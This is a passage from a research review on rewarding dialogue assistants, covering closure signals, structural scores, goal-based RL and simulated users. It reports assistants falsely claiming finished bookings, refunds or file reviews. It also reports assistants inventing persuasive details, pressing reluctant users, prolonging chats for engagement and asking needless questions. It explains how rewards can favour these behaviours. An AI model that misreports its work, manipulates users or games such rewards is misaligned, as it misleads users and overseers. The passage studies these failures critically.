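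Typing also removes much of the evidence. The analysis of the customer's "okay" relies on hearing that it overlapped with the salesperson's next words, and researchers who study reluctance measure pauses in tenths of a second. In a chat log, a four-minute gap might reflect reluctance or an interruption. Intonation is missing too, which leaves only the wording, such as "well", "I guess", reasons for not doing something, questions about the proposal, and a return to the original request. Users may be blunter with a machine than with a person, which would make their refusals easier to detect, but none of these studies looked at that.

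People can also give way after refusing openly. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) imagines an exhausted employee who has to explain a mistake in a report by morning. The employee tells an assistant several times that they are tired and do not want to write it. Each time, the assistant sympathizes and offers an easier way to get it done. Finally, it points out that they are free to close the window but are still there arguing. The employee gives in, finishes the report in half an hour, feels proud and tells the assistant the good news.

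Yao made up this scene to illustrate a theory, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. It does show that a reward based on the last turn would miss the earlier refusals, which show that the employee gave way. The assistant treats the employee's failure to leave as willingness, though people stay in conversations for many reasons. On the other hand, the report may have saved the employee's job, and a good friend might have nagged them in the same way. Whether the assistant was wrong to persist depends on whether the employee would endorse its methods if they saw them clearly, which we can't tell from the transcript.

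### Using resistance in a reward

Signs of resistance are at least observable, and they often come before the user's final "thanks", so they give a developer evidence that the last turn leaves out. The obvious way to use them is to reduce the reward for each one. An assistant could then raise its score by pushing less, which is what the developer wants, but it could also do so by giving in to every objection, like the doctors who prescribe needless antibiotics. Or it could learn to phrase its proposals so that people have little chance to object.

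Research on medical visits suggests that this last method could work. Stivers and Tate report that parents are more likely to agree to vaccinations when the doctor says "He needs three shots today" than when the doctor asks "Are you comfortable with doing three shots today?" More generally, recommendations that invite the patient's view meet with more resistance. This may be partly because doctors choose the gentler form when they expect resistance. But if even some of the difference comes from the wording, lowering an assistant's score when users resist would teach it to announce decisions instead of asking.

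It would be safer to interpret the user's final agreement in light of any earlier resistance. An "okay" would not count as success if the assistant never dealt with an objection the user had raised, or if the user never had a clear chance to say no. The salespeople's calls would fail because the salespeople never asked the question that would have given customers that chance, even though the customers hardly objected.

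This rule would catch some versions of ending C. Suppose the booking fails, and the assistant says Lisbon will be crowded and asks whether the trip is really necessary. The user writes, "Well, it's my sister's birthday." The assistant suggests sending a present and going in the autumn. "I guess," the user replies. The assistant asks whether to set a reminder for the 6th or the 13th of October, and the user writes, "okay, never mind, thanks". The assistant brushed aside the user's reason for going, got only a half-hearted "I guess", and asked about dates before the user had agreed to postpone. A careful reader or a language model could find all of this in the text.

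Ending B contains nothing like that, because the user has no reason to resist good news. Evidence that the user understood doesn't help either, because a reply such as "Great, I'll tell my sister I land at noon" would show only that they had understood a false message.

A demonstration would be more useful if the assistant misled the user with a true statement. Suppose the airline has rejected a booking, and the assistant writes, "I've sent your booking through." If the user says only "thanks", their mistake stays hidden, but if they say, "Great, so I'm flying on Friday," a program can check that against the booking record. An honest assistant would correct the user in its next turn, and a developer could penalize one that did not.

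Ending C can also come about without any trace of pressure. Suppose the assistant invents a strike and tells the user it will close the airport on Friday. The user answers at once, "Oh no! Okay, never mind, thanks." They understand, agree, and have had every chance to object, but they gave up the trip because they believed the assistant. Only checking its claims against the facts would reveal that there was no strike.

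## Scoring conversations by their structure

A developer who trains an assistant needs scores for many thousands of conversations, too many for analysts to study closely, so a program has to score them. Several teams have written programs that score a conversation's structure, including the type of each reply, whether the conversation reaches a goodbye, and how often the assistant repeats itself.

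### Grading the type of reply

In *NC-Bench*, Moore, An and colleagues (2026) turned Schegloff's account of sequences into a test for language models. They chose 14 patterns, such as a user asking the assistant to repeat something or saying "never mind", and prepared at least twenty short dialogues for each. They removed the assistant's last turn from every dialogue and had a model write a new one. A second language model, the judge, then labelled the new turn by its type of action, such as an answer, an acknowledgement or an apology. The reply scored 1 if that type was acceptable for the pattern and 0 if not.

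In the main example, a user asks what "family resemblance" means in Wittgenstein's philosophy, gets a one-sentence definition and says "Got it." A model that replies "Glad to help clarify!" passes. A model that explains the idea again in other words fails, even if the explanation is correct, because the user has closed the sequence. Staying silent or asking whether there is anything else would also pass.

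Moore and colleagues tested six small open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The best scores were 91.11% on ordinary conversation, 86.11% on questions about a supplied passage, and 78.06% on requests that need further details, such as travel bookings. Most failures came from saying too much. When the user closed a sequence, models responded acceptably 75% of the time, and in 81% of the failures they added to their answer. When the user asked them to repeat something, they usually rephrased it instead.

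To check the judge, the team compared its verdicts with one person's on 60 replies. The two agreed on pass or fail for 95% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.899 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample is small and had only one annotator, but the result suggests that a program can apply these categories roughly as a person does.

However, the test grades only the form of a reply. Granting a request and declining it are both acceptable types of reply, and the judge does not check whether a claim to have granted it is true. "Booked. You're in seat 14C" would pass in ending A, where the booking went through, and in ending B, where it failed. "I couldn't book it" would pass in ending D. In ending C, the assistant would pass by accepting the user's "never mind" and dropping the subject. The test is still better than a reward for thanks, because it does not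 favour the lie over the honest report.

One pattern does test something close to honesty. Some questions about the supplied passage have no answer in it, and a model passes only if it says so or asks for clarification. The open models passed between 20% and 65% of these items, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 85%. The judge can catch invented answers because the test's designers already know the passage contains no answer, so any answer is a failure. A developer could catch invented bookings the same way, by running some training conversations with the booking system switched off. Any reply that the judge labelled as granting the request would then be false.

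Moore and colleagues intend their test as a diagnostic. They warn that training a model directly on the patterns could raise its score without making it better at conversation.

### A robot rewarded for goodbyes

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, used closings as a reward. For 12 days they ran a small talking robot beside the floor map of a Japanese shopping mall, where it gave directions and chatted with visitors in more than 1,400 encounters. A GPT-4 model supplied its words. The robot learned only which of six speaking styles to use, each combining a speed (slow, normal or fast) with a level of detail (concise or detailed).

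The team tried three rewards, each worth 1 or 0. The rating reward required the visitor to give a rating of at least 6 out of 7. The closure reward required the conversation to reach a farewell, a thank-you or both. The turns reward required the visitor and the robot to speak at least twice each. Three of the researchers watched by camera and voted on whether the closure and turns conditions were met. The rating and closure rewards had 480 encounters each, and the turns reward had 467.

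The robot chose its style by Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose success rates are unknown. For each style, the program keeps two numbers, α for successes and β for failures. After an encounter with reward r, it updates the numbers for the style it has just used:

α ← α + r

β ← β + (1 − r)

Before the next encounter, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each style from a Beta(α, β) distribution, and the robot uses the style with the highest draw. A style's draws cluster around its success rate so far, and more tightly as evidence builds up. A style with few trials therefore still gets chosen sometimes, but one with a poor record rarely does.

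A style that has bad luck in its first few encounters can thus end up rarely being chosen again. Each style began with five trial encounters. Under the closure reward, normal-concise succeeded in four of its five and slow-detailed in none. If both started from α = β = 1, a common choice, their next draws would come from Beta(5, 2) and Beta(1, 6), and slow-detailed would draw the higher number less than 1% of the time.

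The robot came to favour different styles under each reward. With ratings as the reward, it used normal-detailed in half of encounters, although normal-concise finished with a higher success rate, 63% against 61%. With turns as the reward, it mostly used slow-concise and fast-detailed, which both succeeded about 60% of the time. With closure as the reward, it used normal-concise most often. Slow-detailed and fast-detailed never reached closure, but the robot tried them only nine and eight times, respectively.

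Song and colleagues suggest that detailed answers prolong a conversation and prevent a simple ending. That does not fit the normal-detailed style, in which 38 of 105 encounters reached closure. They also ran the robot using all six styles about equally often and got very different results.

| Style | Closures when closure was the reward | Closures when styles were used equally |
|---|---|---|
| slow, concise | 32 of 96 (33%) | 20 of 74 (27%) |
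| slow, detailed | 0 of 9 | 21 of 72 (29%) |
| normal, concise | 58 of 148 (39%) | 19 of 78 (24%) |
| normal, detailed | 38 of 105 (36%) | 33 of 76 (43%) |
| fast, concise | 44 of 114 (39%) | 38 of 76 (50%) |
| fast, detailed | 0 of 8 | 35 of 74 (47%) |

The style that the closure reward favoured came last when the robot used all six styles equally. Overall, 36% of conversations reached closure when the robot was learning to reach it, and 37% when it was not. Song and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because the equal-use run fell mostly on holidays and the others mostly on weekdays, when different people visit the mall. The zeros are weak evidence in any case, because a style that really reached closure one time in five would still fail eight or nine times in a row about 15% of the time.

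The experiment shows that the choice of reward changes what a system learns in a public place with ordinary visitors. It was an undemanding test of closure, because the robot could change only its pace and the length of its answers. The closure reward did not depend on whether visitors found the shop, so confident wrong directions could also earn a thank-you, but the robot had no way to learn this.

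### The shape of a conversation

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, score a conversation by its structure. Their program turns each message and the user's stated goal into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then measures features of the conversation's path through these embeddings, including the number of turns, how much the assistant's replies resemble each other, the gaps between turns, how far each reply is from the message it answers, and how far the conversation drifts from the goal. A statistical model uses these features to predict how satisfied the user was, and Gooding and Grefenstette propose using the prediction as a reward.

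The experiment used about 2,100 conversations in which paid participants had rated their own satisfaction on a five-point scale. The test was to pick the higher-rated conversation from a pair, so guessing would be right half the time. The structural features alone were right 68.20% of the time. A language model that read the whole transcript was right 70.04% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. The two together reached 80.17%, so the structure must contain information that the language model missed. Gooding and Grefenstette did not train an assistant with this reward.

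One of their examples shows why the features are better than closure alone. A user who is watching television asks the assistant which episode is on. The assistant gets it wrong and apologizes, then fails and apologizes again. The user complains about the delay and changes the subject. A little later the user has to go and thanks the assistant for talking, and the assistant says goodbye. A closure reward would give this conversation the maximum score, but the features register the repeated apologies and the abrupt change of subject.

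But the program reproduces the mistakes in users' ratings, as any reward model does. Some of the patterns would be risky to reward even when the ratings are sound. Longer conversations tended to get lower ratings, so rewarding short ones could favor ending B, which can be over in two turns, over an honest report of failure, which may lead to a long discussion of other flights. Ratings were also highest when a poor first reply led into a steady conversation, so an assistant trained on that pattern might learn to start badly.

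### Confident endings to failed tasks

Ending B would matter less if it were rare. The best evidence on how often it happens comes from *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the τ-bench customer-service test described earlier. *τ²-bench* keeps the simulated user and the check on the final database for airline and retail tasks.

The new test adds a telephone company setting in which the user can act too. If a user's mobile data has stopped working, the assistant may have to talk them through switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone. The user can then check the phone to see whether that helped. The assistant passes if the phone works at the end.

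In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 of these conversations from eight model families and found 1,730 failures. In 616 of these (36%), the assistant's last message said the job was done, for instance that a refund was on its way when the database contained none. Advani calls this false success. In another 44%, the assistant admitted that it could not finish or passed the user to a human, and the rest were unclear. The false success rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it replies. It tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

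False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. Most conversations succeeded, so these cases were about 10% of all airline and retail conversations. Even if every successful conversation also ended with a confident claim, about 12% of the confident endings would be false.

Advani identified false success by searching the last messages of failed conversations for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set". A manual check of 200 cases agreed with the search 91.5% of the time. The count probably includes some honest mistakes, such as when an assistant changes the wrong flight and then reports the change. The simulated user can also cause failures, and Barres and colleagues put its rate of critical errors at 12% in the older retail tasks. These points matter more for judging the models than for judging a closure reward, which would reinforce a false claim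 whatever the reason for it.

In the telephone tasks, false success accounted for only 3% of failures. The user in these tasks can see that the phone still has no signal and object, unlike the user in ending B, who has nothing to check. The low share is consistent with the user's own check discouraging false claims, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because the test has just one setting of this kind and it differs from the others in many ways.

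An obvious remedy is to have another language model read the transcript and decide whether the assistant actually succeeded. Advani tried this with five judge models and five kinds of instruction. He scored each combination by how often the judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing gives 0.5. No combination scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification.

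The judges did even worse when Advani compared false successes with honest failures. Both had failed, but the judges rated the honest one as the bigger failure in 70% to 82% of comparisons. If such a judge were used as a reward, it would score ending B above ending D, as closure does. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

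A much simpler program, which checks only which words and word pairs a conversation contains, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When Advani let each method flag a tenth of the conversations for human review, this program caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. The program would still make a poor reward because it recognizes how false claims are usually worded, and an assistant in training could learn to word them differently.

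Newer models also overstate what they have done, at least in programming work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the model left at least one file unopened, even though a file counted as opened if the model read a single distinctive line. In 52.8% of those runs the model claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files.

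The user may have no reason to doubt an inaccurate report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a model that raised a search's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings, but the page still requested only 100. A user who saw a full page of results might well have thanked the model.

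### When asking is the right reply

Repair is the other part of conversational structure that a developer might score. Models are not yet reliable at it, and they fail in different ways.

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 short maths problems, half of which had no answer. One of the unanswerable problems described rows that each held minus six crayons. A person would probably query a problem like this, but the models declined to give a plain number for only 18% to 45% of them.

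The researchers then challenged every answer by asking either "Are you sure?", with or without naming the answer, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", though 36 was never correct. GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to the solvable problems, but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model abandoned between 31% and 43% of its correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its correct answers to solvable problems but often accepted 36 when the problem had no answer. To score the response to a challenge, a developer has to know whether the first answer was right, because rewarding every change would encourage models to abandon correct answers, as the DeepSeek model did, and rewarding every refusal to change would encourage them to keep wrong ones, as GPT-4o did.

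Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pardon?*, build that kind of knowledge into the score. They tested models that listen to recordings. In one recording, a speaker says "I like steak the most", and the model has to name the speaker's favourite food. The researchers cover either an unimportant word with noise, so that the question still has an answer, or the word "steak", so that it does not. C is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, and asking for clarification there counts as a failure. R is the average score on the unanswerable ones, where the model gets 1 for pointing out what is missing and asking about it, 0.5 for a general "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. The overall score combines the two:

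EAR = 2CR / (C + R)

A model that always answers has an R of 0, and one that always asks has a C of 0, so both score 0 overall. On the easier of two sets of recordings, Gemini 2.5 had a C of 99.5% and an R of 63.0%, for an overall score of 77.2%. Qwen2.5-Omni would have looked fairly dependable on a test of accuracy alone, since it answered 77.3% of the answerable questions correctly, but its R was 1.0% and its overall score was 2.0%.

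Huang and colleagues do not intend the score as a training target, and it covers only single exchanges. It also depends on knowing which questions are unanswerable, and they know this because they added the noise themselves.

### What the four endings would score

The shopping-mall rule, like any reward for displayed completion, would score endings A, B and C as 1 and D as 0. Advani's figures suggest that an assistant would quickly learn to prefer B to D. The airline and retail failures included 601 false successes and only about 400 honest failures, so models already end failed tasks as in B more often than as in D, before anyone rewards them for closure. Training would therefore have many false successes to reinforce.

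*Conversation Analysis, Repair Sequences and Human Computer Interaction* (Alloatti, Di Caro and Bosca, 2021) proposes classifying user-initiated repairs to show how often, where and why an assistant is failing. This is a sensible way to find faults.

Turning the count into a penalty would be a mistake. Suppose a developer gives 1 for closure and subtracts 0.1 for each request for clarification by either party. In an invented version of ending A, the assistant asks, "This Friday or next?", and later the user asks, "Sorry, which airport was that?" In ending D, the user asks, "What do you mean, failed?" and then, "So I haven't got a ticket?" Nobody asks for clarification in B or C.

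| Ending | Reaches thanks or a goodbye | Requests for clarification | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: booked | yes | 2 | 0.8 |
| B: falsely confirmed | yes | 0 | 1.0 |
| C: talked out of the trip | yes | 0 | 1.0 |
| D: honestly reported | no | 2 | −0.2 |

Because of the penalty, the successful booking scores lower than the lie. Without the question about Friday, the assistant might have booked the wrong day, and the user in D confirms that they have no ticket by asking questions. Counting only the user's repairs would raise A to 0.9, still below B. An assistant trained on this score could learn to guess instead of asking, and to write messages that give the user nothing to query, such as short, clear, false statements.

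The method in *Pardon?* suggests a better rule, which is to credit a question when the assistant needed the answer and penalize it when the user had already given it. A program could check whether the user had said which Friday. When the user asks the question, the score should depend on the assistant's reply. If the user in ending B asks, "So I'm definitely on the 9:40?" and the assistant says yes, the repair looks complete in the transcript, and only the airline's record shows that the answer is false.

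## Reaching a goal: reinforcement learning for goal-directed dialogue

A developer who checks the airline's record instead of the transcript is scoring goal attainment. Somebody has to choose the goal, which may be what the user came for, what the operator (the company or charity that runs the assistant) wants from the user, or an aim researchers assign to the assistant for an experiment.

In all three cases, training raises the average of R, regardless of who benefits. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, used the same method to train two assistants. The first counselled people about problems such as stress at work, and its reward depended on how far the person's negative emotion fell on a five-point scale. The second collected donations, and its reward depended on how much of $2 the person gave away. People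 who seek counselling presumably want to feel better. The donors had not asked to be persuaded, and they could keep whatever they did not give.

For the flight booking, a reward based on the user's goal is 1 for ending A and 0 for the others. Suppose the airline has overbooked Friday and rewards its assistant whenever a passenger agrees to travel another time. Ending C then gets the full reward and ending A gets nothing. On most days the airline wants to sell the seat and the user wants to buy it, so a developer who tested the assistant only on those days might never notice that it was serving the airline's goal rather than the user's.

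### Success minus a cost per turn

When researchers began to train dialogue systems by reinforcement learning in the late 1990s, the systems mostly filled in forms. One for booking flights had slots for the departure city, the destination and the date. At each turn it chose from a short list of actions, such as asking for a slot, confirming one or searching the timetable. Developers wanted correct bookings without endless questions, so they rewarded success and charged for every turn. A common version was:

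R = 20 × success − number of turns

A dialogue receives 20 points if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus 1 point per turn. A correct booking therefore scores 14 after 6 turns and 10 after 10 turns. The success reward and the turn penalty determine how careful the system should be. If confirming the date takes two turns, skipping the confirmation saves 2 points but risks losing 20, so skipping raises the expected score only when the chance of a wrong date is below 10%.

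The per-turn penalty can encourage lying when the task is impossible. Suppose the booking system is down, and the conversation takes 2 turns if the assistant lies (B), 4 if it admits the failure and answers the user's questions about it (D), and 5 if it talks the user out of the trip (C). Without the penalty, all three endings score 0. With it, they score −2, −4 and −5, so training favours the lie because it takes the fewest turns. A developer can avoid this by penalising turns only when the task succeeds.

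### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

An assistant built on a language model can say anything, so finding a good strategy by trial and error may take a very long time. Records of human conversations help little if the people in them did the job badly. Hong and colleagues reasoned that it is easier to see what someone should have said after seeing how the other person reacted.

For the donation task they started with 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to the charity Save the Children. The method then has four steps:

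1. GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation, picks three places where the persuader could have done better, and writes a new line for each. A program chooses one of the three at random, cuts the conversation off there and puts in the new line.
2. Another model writes the rest of the conversation, playing both people. Hong and colleagues trained it on the human conversations, because untrained models made the donors too agreeable. They sometimes used a version trained only on the least successful quarter of conversations, so that some donors would remain hard to persuade.
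3. A language model estimates how much the donor would give at the end of the new conversation.
4. Once the collection has grown to five times its original size, the assistant learns from it by offline reinforcement learning, which means that it studies stored conversations and talks to nobody during training.

The last step estimates two quantities. Q(s, a) is the donation to expect if the conversation so far is s and the assistant continues with the word a. V(s) is the donation to expect from s if the assistant continues in the best way. The reward comes only at the end, so training works backwards and moves Q(s, a) towards the value V of the conversation that a leads to. A good opening can therefore get credit even if its own conversation went wrong later, as long as other conversations show how to continue from a similar point. The finished assistant chooses words with probability

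π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × e^(α(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Here π₀ is a model that imitates the stored conversations, and α controls how much the estimates affect the choice of words. If α is 10 and a word is expected to bring in 20 cents less than the best one, its weight relative to the best word falls to e⁻², or about 14%, of what it was under π₀.

In a test with 15 people, the assistant collected an average of $0.57 per conversation. The next best method, which applied the same training to conversations GPT-3.5 had written from scratch, collected $0.52. This 5-cent lead could easily be chance, because donations varied so much (the standard deviation was $0.75) that even an average over 45 conversations would be uncertain by about 11 cents. With simulated donors the lead was much clearer, at $0.85 against $0.64 over 400 conversations per method. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's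 larger share of unfriendly and sceptical donors. But GPT-3.5 played those donors and had also suggested the improved lines, so the assistant may partly have learned what persuades GPT-3.5.

The counselling assistant reduced negative emotion by 1.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the next best method, and people rated it as more helpful.

Neither reward depends on whether the assistant tells the truth. In one sample conversation, the fundraising assistant tells a reluctant parent that it has children of its own and hates to see them suffer. As an improvement, GPT-3.5 suggested mentioning Ahmad, a Syrian boy who could now go to school thanks to donors, and it seems to have made him up. Hong and colleagues also count giving up too early as a weakness of other assistants. When a donor says they are not interested in helping, the trained assistant says it understands and keeps asking. If the donor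 then gives a dollar, the reward is the same whether they have changed their mind or just given in.

### Rewarding progress towards an assigned goal

A developer can also reward progress before the conversation ends. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, score every reply by how much closer it brings the assistant to its goal. They used SOTOPIA, a role-playing test in which two characters each have a private goal, such as buying something for a low price or getting a friend to come on a trip. A language model judges from 0 to 10 how far the assistant has achieved its goal. If the judgement is s before a reply and s′ after it, the reward r is:

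g = (s′ − s) / (10 − s) if the score rises or stays the same

g = (s′ − s) / s if it falls

r = (g + 1) / 2

A reply that raises the score from 6 to 8 achieves half of the possible gain, so g is 0.5 and r is 0.75. A reply that lowers it from 6 to 3 has g = −0.5 and r = 0.25.

The judge sometimes gives different scores to almost identical conversations. The method therefore compares several candidate replies, and if their scores hardly differ, it ignores the scores and rewards each reply for following a strategy that the assistant wrote down beforehand. Imitating expert conversations raised a small model's average goal score from 6.71 to 8.27, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 8.78, compared with 8.19 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also played the other character and assigned the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect how GPT-4o responds and scores.

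Wang and colleagues worry that assistants trained to reach goals may learn "shortcut utterances" that succeed without any real social understanding, and they introduced the written strategy partly to prevent this. The strategy may well make replies more coherent, but it does not stop an assistant from faithfully following a manipulative one. In their ethics statement, they say they restricted the rewards to "task-based rather than influence-based outcomes", but when the task is to get a friend to come on a trip, the assistant succeeds by influencing the friend.

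An operator may not need to train the model. In ordinary chat, a model that reasons privately before replying usually loses that reasoning by its next turn. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented each of the model's remarks as a call to a software tool and the other person's answer as the tool's output. The model then kept its earlier reasoning and handled the conversation like one long tool-use task. They compared the two formats in nearly 16,000 simulated conversations, and the model got closer to its goal with the tool format in every kind of task.

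The clearest gains came in bargaining, where the model played a buyer. The buyer's score is (m − p) / (m − t), where p is the agreed price, t is the buyer's target price, and m is the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's targets. If the buyer's target is $80 and the seller's is $100, a price of $85 scores 0.5. The new format raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.73 for Qwen3.8-Flash and from 0.38 to 0.51 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Average donations in the Save the Children task rose from $0.68 to $0.76 for Qwen and from $0.67 to $0.69 for DeepSeek. Keeping the reasoning in ordinary chat did not help Qwen as much, so the tool format itself seems to matter.

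The buyer in these bargains saves money at the seller's expense, so the assistant has served the user well only if the user is the buyer. Chen and colleagues changed no model weights, so a developer who trains with a good success condition still has to consider what an operator may later write into the model's instructions.

### Rewarding the assistant when the user stays

Many operators want people to keep talking. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, made this the reward for a companion in an online game. They used 3.4 million conversations between players and game characters to train a simulated user, which begins each reply with a marker for carrying on or for ending the conversation. If P is the probability that it chooses to end, the assistant's reward for that turn is:

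r = 1 − min(2αP, 1)

The multiplier α starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 every ten training steps, which makes the simulated user steadily less patient. When P is 0.2, the reward is 0.6 at the start of training and 0.52 after 100 steps. The method also counts the rewards of possible later turns, so that the assistant doesn't optimize only for the next turn, and it looks further ahead early in the conversation.

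Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can game this kind of reward by prolonging the conversation, whether by repeatedly asking pointless questions, trying to hold on to the user, or telling the user what to do. They instruct the assistant not to detain people with phrases such as "Wait" and "Don't rush".

The training made simulated conversations longer, from 3.91 exchanges to 5.23. Five people then held 20 conversations with each version. Their conversations also got longer, from 4.53 exchanges to 4.95, but their average rating for engagingness went from 2.79 to 2.77 out of 4. GPT-5, acting as a judge, had reported an improvement from 3.70 to 3.82. This small sample gives no sign that people stayed longer because they enjoyed themselves more.

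This reward would be a poor choice for an assistant meant to complete a task. In ending A, the user leaves because they have a seat on the plane, and an assistant that dragged out the booking would receive more reward than one that finished it. The reward can still discourage lies that the user can expose. In one sample conversation, a version of the companion trained by a simpler method offers to send the user a bubble tea and claims to have written down their office address. The user asks where the office is, the companion cannot answer, and the user leaves.

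### Needless questions

A simulated user can also stand in for someone whose goal the assistant is supposed to serve. CollabLLM, the method that scores each reply by playing out the conversations that might follow it, gives its simulated user a goal that the assistant cannot see. The score for a finished conversation resembles the old slot-filling formula:

R = S − min(λ × length, 1) + I

S measures how well the result matches a known solution, λ sets the size of the penalty for length, and I is the interactivity rating, from 0 to 1.

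In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies the program immediately but wrongly assumes that the user wants common words left out. Another asks what the user needs. A judge that rates each reply on its own prefers the first. A check for correct code gives both 0, because the first program is wrong and the second reply contains no code yet. When the method looks two or three turns ahead, the question scores much higher because it leads to a program that works.

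The version trained furthest in this way solved 16.5% of maths problems, compared with 12.5% for a model that had only been told to ask questions, and 13% of its programs passed their tests, compared with 11%. A language model's ratings of interactivity rose much more, by 46% on average, but the reward used in training had included such a rating. The trial with 201 people is better evidence, as 56.9% of those who used CollabLLM scored their finished document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model.

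The assistant also learned to ask for clarification when it should have answered. On a separate test of questions about a text, it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%, although it asked for clarification of 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. One participant in the human trial complained that it kept asking for information they had already given.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a far larger model. The company trained Beam partly on customer-service and personal-assistant tasks with a simulated user, who sometimes withheld details until the model asked. The reward was 1 if the result met every requirement and 0 otherwise. Beam then started asking needless questions in ordinary conversations, where users weren't withholding anything.

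To correct this, Reflection AI added two graders to the reward it used for open-ended conversation. One lowered the score for unnecessary content, such as unneeded follow-up questions. The other lowered it for withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. The company set the strength of each penalty by how often human judgements agreed with the problems that grader flagged. It reports that unnecessary questions became less common but does not say by how much.

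The report also offers a way of predicting which habits will spread. If π is the share of replies that show a habit, and g is how far such replies outscore the alternatives, then

rate of change of ln(π / (1 − π)) = k × g × π(1 − π)

where k is a constant that depends on the training set-up. The quantity on the left is the log-odds of the habit. A habit grows if it scores better than the alternatives and grows fastest, on this scale, when about half of replies already show it. At 50%, π(1 − π) is 0.25, and at 1% it is about 0.01, so the common habit spreads 25 times as fast for the same advantage. After fitting k to a single run, Reflection AI correctly predicted whether unwanted habits would grow or shrink under different rewards.

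Penalizing each turn rewards finishing sooner, and even a small reward of this kind could make false reports much more common. False reports already made up nearly half of Advani's airline and retail failures, which is close to the share at which habits spread fastest.

### When the simulated user forgets what it wants

All of these methods depend on how well the simulated user follows its instructions. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) split simulated users' instructions into parts, such as booking a flight, preferring an aisle seat or being short-tempered, and checked which parts the simulators carried out. The simulators failed on 10% to 40% of the parts, depending on the model. These were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

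The researchers closely read about 50 conversations. A third of the failures came from the simulator forgetting or mixing up parts of the goal, such as returning an item that the user was meant to exchange. Another 23% came from contradicting the instructions, such as inventing a card number when the user was meant to have no card details to hand. In 21%, the simulator ended the conversation too early or never ended it. The rest came from running out of turns or getting stuck on one part of the goal.

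One simulated user is supposed to refuse store credit but accepts it when the assistant offers it. Suppose the shop gives no cash refunds, no real customer with this goal would take credit, and the simulator wrongly takes it 20% of the time. If the reward is 1 whenever the user accepts a settlement, an assistant that explains the policy and stops gets 0, while one that presses every user to take store credit averages 0.2. Training will then favour pressing, though it would only annoy real customers.

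Checking the result against the user's written goal removes that incentive, but it wrongly gives a score of 0 to an assistant that arranges the credit because the simulated user has clearly agreed to it.

Mehri and colleagues reduced the problem by listing the parts of the goal, updating the list after each turn and showing it to the simulator. This improved success by up to 5.4 percentage points, and training the simulator to do this tracking itself improved it by up to 14.1 points. The list also records when a user tried to do something but could not for reasons outside their control, so the user in ending D would not count as having failed.

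A simulated customer that always sticks to its original goal isn't quite realistic either, because real people change their minds, sometimes after the assistant tells them something useful. Training with a simulator that is too easily swayed teaches the assistant to push, but if the simulator can't be swayed at all, the assistant gets no credit for pointing out that the Thursday flight costs half as much.

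### What the world can check

When reaching a goal changes something outside the conversation, rewarding that change has an advantage over rewarding closure or thanks, because the assistant cannot raise its score by changing what the user believes. In ending B, the airline's database contains no booking, so the reward is 0 however convincing the false confirmation is.

Checks against the outside world also need testing. Reflection AI removed tasks with requirements that the instructions never mentioned, tasks in which the simulated user might reveal the answer, and tasks that an assistant could pass without changing anything. The last rule prevents rewards for doing nothing, but it seems to exclude cases like ending D, where the assistant can't rightly change anything and should say so. A model trained only on tasks it can complete gets no practice in admitting failure.

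Many requests have no outcome that can be checked. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task with a well-defined reward, and that in general conversation the only signal may be success or failure. For writing tasks, Wu and colleagues took an existing article, gave the simulated user a summary of it, and scored the assistant's document by its similarity to the original. This score can be used as a reward in training, but when a real person asks for help with a blog post, there is no finished post to compare the draft with.

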